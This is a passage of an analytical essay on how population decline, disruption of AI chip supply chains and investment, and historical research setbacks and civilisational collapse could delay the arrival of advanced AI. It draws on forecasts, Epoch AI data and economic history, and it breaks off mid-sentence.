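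South Korea is an early test of how a shrinking workforce affects economic growth. An interviewer on the Works in Progress podcast noted that its working-age population had fallen by about two million in six years while output kept growing. Fernández-Villaverde answered that growth is now 2 to 3% a year, down from 5 or 6%. Some of that slowdown would have happened anyway, because South Korea used to grow quickly by catching up with richer countries.

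### Is there enough time for AI?

A decline that begins in the 2050s is too late to affect the shorter AI forecasts. Anyone who starts work as a researcher at 25 in 2050 is already alive, so falling births can do little to reduce the supply of AI researchers before then. The next table uses Hanson's formula to convert dates from forecasts that assume undisturbed research. The conversion assumes that AI research shrinks with the rest of the economy from 2054.

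| Forecast | Date with steady growth | Halving every 120 years | Halving every 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (researchers' 2024 survey) | 2042 | 2042 | 2042 |
| AGI (LEAP experts, even odds) | Late 2050s | Late 2050s | Late 2050s |
| Full automation of labour (2024 survey) | 2098 | About 2180 | Not before a recovery |
| Human-level AI (Hanson) | 2150 | Not before a recovery | Not before a recovery |

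Full automation misses the deadline by only one year in the last column, which shows how sensitive these results are. The miss means little because the date of the peak is uncertain by thirty years.

Hanson's pessimism about AI makes sense if this window is combined with his 2012 estimate of the field's pace. At that pace, 73 more years' worth of innovation would take AI only another 18 to 37% of the way to human-level ability. He also worries that policies to slow AI would make the deadline even harder to meet. But his argument depends mostly on the slow pace, so anyone who accepts that progress has been faster in recent years can agree with everything he says about population and still expect AI to arrive in time.

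The conversion is probably too pessimistic for the later dates as well, because AI research uses a small but growing share of the world's output. If that share were 1% at the peak and then doubled every 60 years while the economy halved, it would reach 8% after 180 years and spending on AI research would stay constant. That would not guarantee steady progress, since Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress usually takes more and more research. AI developers also buy chips from an industry that relies on a huge market to cover its fixed costs, so the same spending may buy fewer chips in a smaller economy.

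Population decline is a much more serious problem for someone who accepts the duration claim. If the population peaks in 2054, another century's worth of innovation, counted from 2026, would fit into Hanson's window only if the population then took about 170 years to halve. That requires a world fertility rate of roughly 1.86, higher than Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect even in very religious societies. With the UN's later peak, a century's worth would fit if the population halved every 60 years. Two centuries' worth would fit only if halving took about 1,400 years, meaning the population was practically stable.

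## What AI research runs on and how it could be cut off

Falling birth rates would weaken AI research over decades. A war, a financial crash or a fuel shortage could cut off its supplies within months, because only a few companies make the chips it runs on, and most of the best chips come from Taiwan.

### Chips, power, money and people

AI developers train and run their systems on specialised chips that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025. Very few companies can carry out any given stage of producing these chips.

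| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia, with over 66% of the computing capacity in use, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei |
| Building the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, alone |
| Making the processors | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), for nearly all leading AI chips |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
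| Packaging processor and memory together | TSMC |

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were the tightest stages of AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Makers of phones, computers and other products presumably took most of the remaining processors. AI developers therefore share the cost of processor factories with a much larger market, whereas the memory and packaging lines have hardly any other customers.

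AI data centres also need electricity. By late 2025 they could draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

The money comes from a small group of companies too. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the biggest AI companies spent close to $450 billion on data centres in 2025. Large cloud companies have announced about $725 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering reports that the four largest cloud companies buy about half of Nvidia's output. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

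The specialists are probably easier to replace than the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the leading laboratories' staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, at least half of a laboratory's employees have been there for less than a year, so new people evidently become useful quickly. AI researchers and the engineers who run TSMC's chip factories could also move to another country if they had to, but the factories couldn't.

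### More compute or better software

AI improves because developers use more compute and use it more efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training run have the same effect as roughly tripling compute each year. Together, these three trends are equivalent to raising compute about 40-fold a year. Measured in doublings, compute contributes about 40% of that progress and software about 60%.

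The software figure is very uncertain. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of 10-fold a year for all software improvements, including better training data, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Compute's share of progress would be 68% at the low end of that range and 28% at the high end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3-fold a year for algorithms, based on how fast the price of running AI models has fallen.

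This split makes software look more independent of compute than it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested this way reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold in their smaller runs to 26-fold in runs with 30 times as much.

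Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the older design. Two innovations that work better at larger scale account for 88% of it, again counted in doublings: the transformer, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Most of this gain would not have appeared if budgets had never grown. However, their experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so the extrapolation is risky. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

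Researchers need compute for experiments as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on the final training of its products and that most of the rest went on experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence with an equation much like Jones's:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

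A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. As in Jones's model, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and of the length of tasks AI can complete.

If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. Suppose they had been improving 3.5-fold a year and β is 1, a value chosen for illustration. After ten years with fixed compute, they would be 13 to 14 times better, a gain that used to take about two years.

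The model leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, so it could be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could speed up without any growth in compute or human labour if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% and rising. Lifland and colleagues, writing two months later, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is already making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Laboratories may therefore soon be able to do much more with the chips they have.

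### Installed chips and new chips

If the supply of new chips were cut off, AI developers' existing chips would last for some time. The world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Developers typically train leading models on a chip design for about 3.9 years after its release. They usually stop because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity, so without new chips they could keep training leading models on the old ones for longer.

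The stock is also young. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows 3.3-fold a year, which means about 70% of it is less than a year old. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, total compute would stop growing long before the existing compute was lost. Researchers could even gain some for a while by taking chips away from paying customers.

Making new chips requires every stage of the supply chain to work at once. One missing gas, machine or packaging line can hold up the rest.

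### A war or blockade over Taiwan

An invasion of Taiwan could stop TSMC even if its factories survived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that sanctions against China would shut down most of the world's AI chip production, whether or not other countries joined the fighting. A blockade might have the same effect without sanctions. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only about eleven days' supply of liquefied natural gas, which provides more than 30% of its electricity. TSMC uses about 8% of the island's power. The government would probably ration electricity to everyone else first, but that would only delay a shutdown.

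If Taiwan's exports stopped, AI researchers would notice little in the first weeks, because chips already on their way would arrive and existing data centres would keep running. Within a few months, builders would be finishing data centres with no chips to put in them. Samsung and Intel could not easily take over, since their factories also use materials and parts from Taiwan. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which would help, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan.

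Suppose it took five years to replace the lost factories, and the world's compute stayed constant during that time. The five-year figure is only an illustration, because the real time would depend on the damage and on how much governments were willing to spend. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, with β again at 1 and training compute previously growing 4.5-fold a year, those five years would produce roughly as much progress as nine months did before, so advanced AI would arrive a little over four years late.

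A great war could do much more harm than that, for instance by destroying data centres or starting a depression. AI systems that speed up research could shorten the delay. The effect of an invasion also depends on its timing. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, an invasion in 2028 would come too late to prevent it, and one in early 2027 would still leave the laboratories with the chips they had already installed.

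### A crash in AI investment

A crash would begin with investors. If AI revenue disappointed them, laboratories that rely on outside money would cut their compute budgets, and cloud companies would cancel data centres they could not rent out. Makers of high-bandwidth memory would then stop expanding, because AI uses nearly all of their output, while processor factories could still sell to phone makers. When investors returned, memory and packaging would probably delay the recovery.

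The existing chips would still be there, however, and they would be cheap, so a laboratory that could still pay its staff might be able to rent more compute than before. New chips could also get much cheaper. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI gives the example of a chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 and sells for $40,000. If Nvidia gave up its entire gross profit, customers could buy the same number of chips for a quarter of the money. Nvidia would never give up all of it, because this profit also pays for designing the next generation of chips, but it could cut prices a lot before output had to fall.

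The largest spenders can also withstand a loss of investor confidence better than a start-up can, because Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon pay for much of their construction with profits from their other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI from the Persian Gulf is tens of billions of dollars a year, which is a lot for OpenAI or Anthropic to lose but a small part of total investment in AI.

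Slower growth in spending could be enough to cause a long delay. Whitfill and colleagues compared OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, with a continuation of the earlier trend. Under the slowdown, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would. The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow years.

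By this reasoning, a crash that stopped compute from growing for several years would hurt AI research about as much as losing Taiwan for as long, although an industry with intact factories should recover faster. There was no sign of a crash by November 2026. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was still growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold.

### A long shortage of energy or materials

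The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran tested how AI copes with shortages. It stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and halted helium production at Ras Laffan in Qatar on 2 March. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, and prices rose by 40 to 100%.

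Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and to find tiny leaks in vacuum chambers, and have no good substitute for it. Companies collect helium as a by-product of natural gas, so they can't quickly produce more. Chipmakers depended heavily on Qatar for their supply. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reported that South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier.

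Yet chip production continued. SK Hynix had helium stocks and other suppliers, and TSMC said in March that it expected no notable effect. Scientific American reported that the helium market had been in surplus before the war. By July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Shipments of the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google even rose 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to about 800,000.

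Epoch AI had predicted in April that the war would probably not interrupt AI chip production, because chipmakers can outbid almost everyone else. By one estimate, they use 24% of the world's helium, so two-thirds of the usual supply would be enough for them if hospitals and other buyers went without. They can also outbid most other buyers for power. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, a few per cent of its revenue. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70% after the strait closed, but Epoch AI thought power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten the factories.

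Existing data centres are nearly as safe. In the United States, an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000. Planned data centres are more vulnerable, since a rise of 10 or 20% in total costs could make some of them unprofitable. A long energy shortage would therefore slow the growth of compute. Europe and Asia would be affected first, because the United States produces more gas than it uses and its gas prices barely moved.

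Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, reported that China was putting its own users ahead of everyone else when it restricted helium exports on 10 July. If many countries did this at once, or if Taiwan lost electricity, high profits would do little to help chipmakers. The Iran war is good evidence that the industry can survive losing one major supplier for several months, but not much evidence about whether it could survive a worldwide shortage lasting ten years.

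### What chip controls did to Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories have worked with restricted compute since October 2022, when the United States broadly banned sales of advanced AI chips to China. They have coped partly by getting foreign chips anyway. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That would put the total at around 2 million, compared with more than 15 million worldwide.

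Chip shortages still caused delays. In 2025, DeepSeek's next model stalled after the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia GPU export restrictions*. In July 2026, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within 48 hours of releasing its Kimi K3 model because it was running out of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*.

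Moonshot and others also rented chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for such rentals above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its foreign compute, according to a person familiar with its operations quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person also said the compute available in China couldn't make up the difference.

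This is a forecast from an unnamed source, and the time between releases is a crude measure of progress. Still, it roughly matches what we would expect from the models of compute, in which work slows a lot but doesn't stop. Other Chinese laboratories may suffer less. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their work to Huawei's chips.

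The case is also harder to interpret because these laboratories have relied on more than chips. Anthropic says it observed nearly 200 million exchanges in which Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, appeared to be using its models' answers to train their own. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer reach a given ability with much less compute. American companies have become better at blocking it, which is one reason Zhipu's next flagship model is late. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation.

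### Could one bloc, or a small economy, carry on alone?

No country leads at every stage of the supply chain. The United States designs most of the chips but depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. The United States and its allies already do nearly everything without Chinese chipmakers, so they could carry on alone as long as Taiwan remained one of those allies.

China comes closest to having a complete domestic chain, but its chain is far less productive. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and its processors had stalled at a manufacturing generation several years old, as Chris McGuire, a former US official, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Its memory shortage is even worse. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia even if smugglers brought it ten times the memory it could get from Chinese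 factories, which implies about 1% without the smuggling. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX.

Even so, a bloc with Huawei's chips could do serious research. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If software progress cuts the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much faster rate for developers repeating what others have already done, which would cut the time to about seven months.

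AI developers can keep competing without much income. Cheryl Wu and Epoch AI's Anson Ho found that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Many medium-sized countries could afford Anthropic's 2023 compute bill of $433 million.

But a country that spends that much can buy good chips only because a far larger economy makes them. If it had to build its own factories, it would need enough customers to pay for them, and AI developers bought only about an eighth of the advanced processors made in 2025. A small economy cut off from the rest of the world would probably have to use its existing chips, or the older kinds it could make itself. It would also have no leader to copy. Chinese laboratories are catching up quickly by following richer ones, so their pace is a poor guide to how fast anyone would advance if the whole world lost its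 best chip factories at once.

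## What past wars, depressions and state failures did to research

Governments have expelled scientists, bombs have wrecked laboratories, and whole countries have stopped paying researchers. Economists have measured some of the damage. AI research has also had two long funding slumps, but no large AI industry has yet lost its chips or its investors.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

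Research often loses people and equipment together in a disaster, which makes it hard to tell which loss matters more. Germany lost them at different times. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents in the 1930s, and Allied bombs hit universities in the 1940s. Neither was a response to how well the research was going, so later differences in output probably reflect the losses.

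*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how losing scientists and losing buildings and equipment affected research output. Losing 10% of the scientists initially reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and output was still lower in the long run. Losing 10% of the buildings and equipment initially reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much, and that effect faded.

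Losing star scientists was especially harmful, because they attract other good scientists. It seems to have mattered less that their colleagues could no longer consult them. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, cite two other studies by Waldinger. In one, doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left Germany, while in the other, the colleagues who stayed behind were as productive as before.

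The four-to-one ratio probably doesn't apply to AI. A German mathematician of the 1930s could work in almost any room with a library nearby, but AI research needs chips, which are probably harder to replace than its researchers. Even so, a chip factory relies on engineers who know how to run it, and their experience would be harder to replace than the building. German universities also recovered from the bombing only because there was money to rebuild and materials to buy.

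### Journals that came 500 days late

Research can suffer when scientists lose contact with each other, even if no laboratory closes. When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in Germany and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the separation with a boycott that officially ended in June 1926.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures part of this break using date stamps in Harvard's library. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists also held only seven large international congresses between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914.

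The share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the opposing camp then fell by about 85%, relative to work from their home country. Citations to the other side's pre-war papers didn't fall in the same way, which suggests that patriotism wasn't the main cause. Iaria and his co-authors conclude that scientists mostly hadn't heard of the new work.

To find out whether this harmed research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same country. American biochemists had relied on the best research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on the best research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who depended on the other camp also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The declines were largest among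 the most productive scientists. Deaths don't explain the result, since more than 6,500 obituaries showed that scientists who relied on foreign research were no more likely to die than others.

The 30% is a difference between two groups, so it leaves out any harm the war did to both. It also can't be converted into a delay for science as a whole. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, before the boycott had formally ended, though they might have done it sooner in a less divided world.

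A similar split in AI would most harm laboratories that closely follow leading research abroad. The internet makes it much harder than in 1917 to keep published work from a rival, but it doesn't spread results that a company never publishes.

### What became of Soviet scientists

The fall of the Soviet Union is the best modern example of state support for research suddenly ending. Ganguli's 2011 draft of *Saving Soviet Science* puts 26.6% of the world's scientists and engineers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1988, slightly more than in North America. Within a few years, many scientists in the former Soviet Union were earning a few dollars a month, or nothing.

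*Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that Russia's total spending on civilian science fell about threefold during the 1990s, and federal spending fell about fivefold. By 1998 the number of people working in research and development had fallen to 44% of its 1990 level. Institutes nearly stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying salaries. Some rented out rooms, and many kept "ghost members" who worked elsewhere.

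Most of these scientists did not continue their research in the West. According to Dezhina and Graham, for each scientist who emigrated in the early 1990s, about ten took other kinds of work inside Russia. Of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993, the peak years, only 20 to 40% stayed in science. Together, these estimates imply that 2 to 4% of the people who left Russian science at that time continued it abroad. The estimates are rough, partly because nobody counted the people who took other jobs while still officially employed by an institute, but even a large error would leave the share small.

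The emigrants who did continue were unusually good. Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists in *Who Leaves and Who Stays* and found that emigrants were younger and had been more productive than those who stayed. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) describes the same exodus as both a loss for Russia and a source of lasting contributions to international projects.

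Mathematicians are the easiest to follow because the American Mathematical Society records who published what. Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated and went on publishing. The 336 who settled in the United States had published, on average, 10 more papers each than those who never left. From 1992 to 2008, they published 20 more papers each than the average American mathematician.

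Yet Borjas and Doran found that the Soviet newcomers did not greatly increase the total number of papers in American mathematics. Americans who worked on the same subjects published less than their earlier careers would have predicted, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly filled this gap. Universities had a limited number of posts, so a job for a Soviet mathematician often meant one fewer for an American.

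Disruption in one country can drive its best researchers abroad without much of its research moving with them. More of the research should carry over in a growing field. AI laboratories that double their staff in a year could absorb refugees without turning anyone away, unless a crash had forced them to stop hiring.

Unlike the First World War, the Soviet collapse also helped research by making it easier for scientists to share their work across borders. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades, and the authorities had opened the letters they sent abroad. Once they could talk freely, the share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled, and even papers from before the collapse attracted more attention. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, for help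 and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

### Five hundred dollars

Keeping scientists at work after the Soviet Union collapsed turned out to be cheap. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist with at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988. Scientists with three papers were probably much like those with two, so comparing the two groups is a useful way to measure the grant's effect.

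*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) compared scientists just above and just below the publication cutoff for a grant. It found that the grants more than doubled publications and led scientists to stay in research, and that these effects were long-lasting. Over 28,000 people received grants of $500 each, about $14 million in total. The results apply to scientists near the cutoff, and a grant might have made less difference to someone with 30 papers.

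Money from abroad couldn't fully replace normal research careers in Russia. The share of Russian researchers who were under 40 fell from about 33% in 1994 to 26% in 1998, according to Dezhina and Graham. The total number of researchers didn't begin to rise again until 1999. A country that loses a generation of young scientists has fewer people to train the next one, which may be why losing scientists also did such lasting harm in Germany.

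### Research through the Depression

In the United States, by contrast, corporate research grew during the Great Depression. American companies employed 6,274 people in research and development in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to Field's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026). Most of that growth came during years of mass unemployment. Companies also founded slightly more research laboratories per year from 1929 to 1936 than from 1919 to 1928.

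Field has long argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. His evidence is total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital. It rises when people find ways to produce more with the same labour and capital. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003), he calculates that it grew by 2.27% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.97% in the 1920s and 1.51% from 1941 to 1948.

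*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) disputes the claim that US total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1930s. It makes a larger allowance for workers' rising education, which lowers the growth rate for 1929 to 1941 to 1.86% a year, below its estimates of 1.98% for 1948 to 1960 and 2.21% for 1960 to 1973. But 1.86% is still fast growth, and whether the 1930s rank first or third matters little to the question of whether a depression stops innovation.

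Productivity is an indirect measure of research, because better roads and factory layouts raise it too. The patent record is more mixed. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, found that in the areas the Depression hit hardest, independent inventors lost access to finance and had a large, lasting decline in patenting, while large firms innovated more. An earlier version, *Crisis Innovation*, adds that some inventors moved into firms, and that later inventors cited the patents of those years as often as before.

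An AI crash might follow the same course, with start-ups failing and their staff moving to companies that can pay for research out of profits. But AI needs a lot of capital, and Nanda and Nicholas found in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* that failing banks did particular harm to research firms in capital-intensive industries. The national effect was milder because enough research firms were in places with healthier banks, or needed less capital.

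The biggest difference between research in the United States in the 1930s and in Russia in the 1990s may be who paid for it. At the end of the 1980s, about 97% of the money for Soviet science came from the federal budget, so when the state failed, almost nobody else was ready to fund it. American companies had their own reasons to hire chemists, and many could still afford to during the Depression. Funding for AI research today is closer to the American case.

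The Second World War interrupted American progress more than the Depression had. Growth in research jobs slowed after 1941, and manufacturing productivity fell sharply as factories switched to unfamiliar products. Field calls the war a detour for productivity. But wartime scientists also produced radar and atomic energy, achievements that productivity figures don't fully capture.

### The two AI winters

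An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it drop sharply. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980. The second began in 1987 and ended in 1993 according to the EA Forum, or in 2000 according to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*.

Disappointment caused the first AI winter. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had not had the major impact its supporters had promised in any area. British funders then cut AI heavily, although work continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. According to an earlier version of *AI winter*, British AI research revived on a large scale only in 1983, when the government's £350 million Alvey programme began funding it. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA reduced its support for academic AI and, according to Holloway's *The First AI Winter*, stopped funding a speech-understanding project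 at Carnegie Mellon University. The second winter began when a commercial AI industry worth about a billion dollars started to collapse.

Together the AI winters lasted between 12 and 19 years, depending on when the second ended. They delayed AI by less than that, because some research continued and the winters were not the only thing holding it back. Researchers kept working on the theory of neural networks through the 1970s winter, and the approach was popular again by the mid-1980s. After that, they mainly lacked compute until the video game industry's chips supplied it, and the AI winters didn't slow that industry.

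People can also mistake the slow progress that caused the AI winters for an effect of them. Funders cut budgets because the results were poor, and the results might have stayed poor with more money. But a better-funded field might have trained more students, or built special chips before the games industry supplied them. A few years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay, and more than ten would be hard to defend, but nobody has measured it.

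Hanson extrapolated his long estimate from progress between 1992 and 2012. If the second AI winter lasted until 2000, it covered eight of those years. The slow progress would then partly reflect a lack of funding, making it a poor guide to a field that now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### When there is no outside

In nearly all of these cases, people elsewhere kept research going. Scientists whom the Nazis dismissed could look for posts in Britain and America. Vladimir Fortov, who had run Russia's main research foundation, estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995. The Alvey programme was itself a response to a large Japanese computing project. The Depression is the closest to an exception because it hit most of the world at once, but large American companies remained solvent and the economy recovered within about a decade.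 It therefore provides little evidence about the centuries of decline that Hanson predicts.

A global version of the Russian collapse would be much worse. If the world's research staff shrank to 44% of its former size and stayed there, the pace of discovery in Jones's model of innovation would immediately fall to between 44% and 54% of its previous rate, depending on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Advanced AI that needed five more years of research at the old pace would then take about ten, and if it needed 150 it would take about 300. With a 0.5% annual risk of a permanent interruption, the chance of finishing would fall only from 97.5% to 95% if AI had been five years away, but from 47% to about 22% if it had been 150 years away.

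Even this is too optimistic if the remaining staff are researchers in name only. Dezhina and Graham report an informal estimate that only about a tenth of Russia's researchers were working full time in science. Soros could keep a Russian scientist at work for $500 because the dollar economy was intact and $500 was a small sum there. In a worldwide collapse, no intact economy would be left to send such help.

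## Whether a collapsed civilisation could try again

A worldwide collapse could stop all AI research, kill most people, and leave the survivors without industry or even farming. Whether anyone ever built advanced AI would then depend on how much their descendants could rebuild.

### Late or never

Bostrom finds it hard to think of a global collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from, so he expects a new advanced civilisation to emerge eventually. It might last, or it might collapse too. He calls a repeating cycle of collapse and rebuilding "recurrent collapse".

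Bostrom doubts that a cycle of collapse and recovery could go on forever. Its cause would have to keep civilisation within a fairly narrow range, bringing down every advanced civilisation, including those that tried to learn from earlier collapses, without ever killing everybody. Even if the cycle lasted many millennia, he expects it would end in extinction, a stable civilisation or a posthuman condition.

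Recurrent collapse would prevent advanced AI only if every civilisation fell before building it. If AI is just a few years away, it would be a strange coincidence for civilisations to be able to reach roughly the level of 2026 but always collapse just before building AI. If AI needs another 150 years of research, a limit that no civilisation passes could much more easily lie between today's technology and AI.

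In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether people can reverse it. A civilisation that hasn't recovered after centuries may still be able to. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

They don't require a recovered civilisation to have today's technology. That is reasonable because they are asking whether humanity still has a viable future, but developing advanced AI requires more. A peaceful world of farms, windmills and printing presses might meet their standard without ever building a computer.

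### Centuries or millennia

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it could take centuries. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question with funding from the Forethought Foundation, tried to calculate how long recovery would take. She posted the results on the EA Forum as a rough draft and warned that parts of it were probably wrong.

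Rodriguez starts from a severe case in which the survivors' descendants live by hunting and gathering. She expects them to take up farming again within years if the climate allows, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict, because it has arisen only once. The first industrial revolution came about 10,000 years after farming began, so she takes that as the average wait. In her pessimistic case, humanity was lucky to industrialise so early, and the average wait is 90,000 years.

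She then estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but ruins to scavenge | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
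| All five multiplied | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the waits by these speeds gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

Rodriguez's figure for institutions is the largest effect in the table and the one she trusts least, calling it very speculative. The other four effects multiply to between 0.5 and 9, which would make her best guess roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her hope of recovery within centuries therefore depends on survivors keeping habits such as the scientific method and respect for property, perhaps through generations of foraging. Those habits seem more likely to last if the collapse is shallow.

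Rodriguez also put the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. She compared how long recovery would take with the risk of natural extinction, which is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, judging by how long the human genus has survived. If she uses only the much shorter record of our own species, the odds fall to between 32% and 99%. In both cases she assumes that people will industrialise again if they survive long enough, which is the point in dispute. She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

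Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse*, reached a slower estimate by adding up three stages from the historical record:
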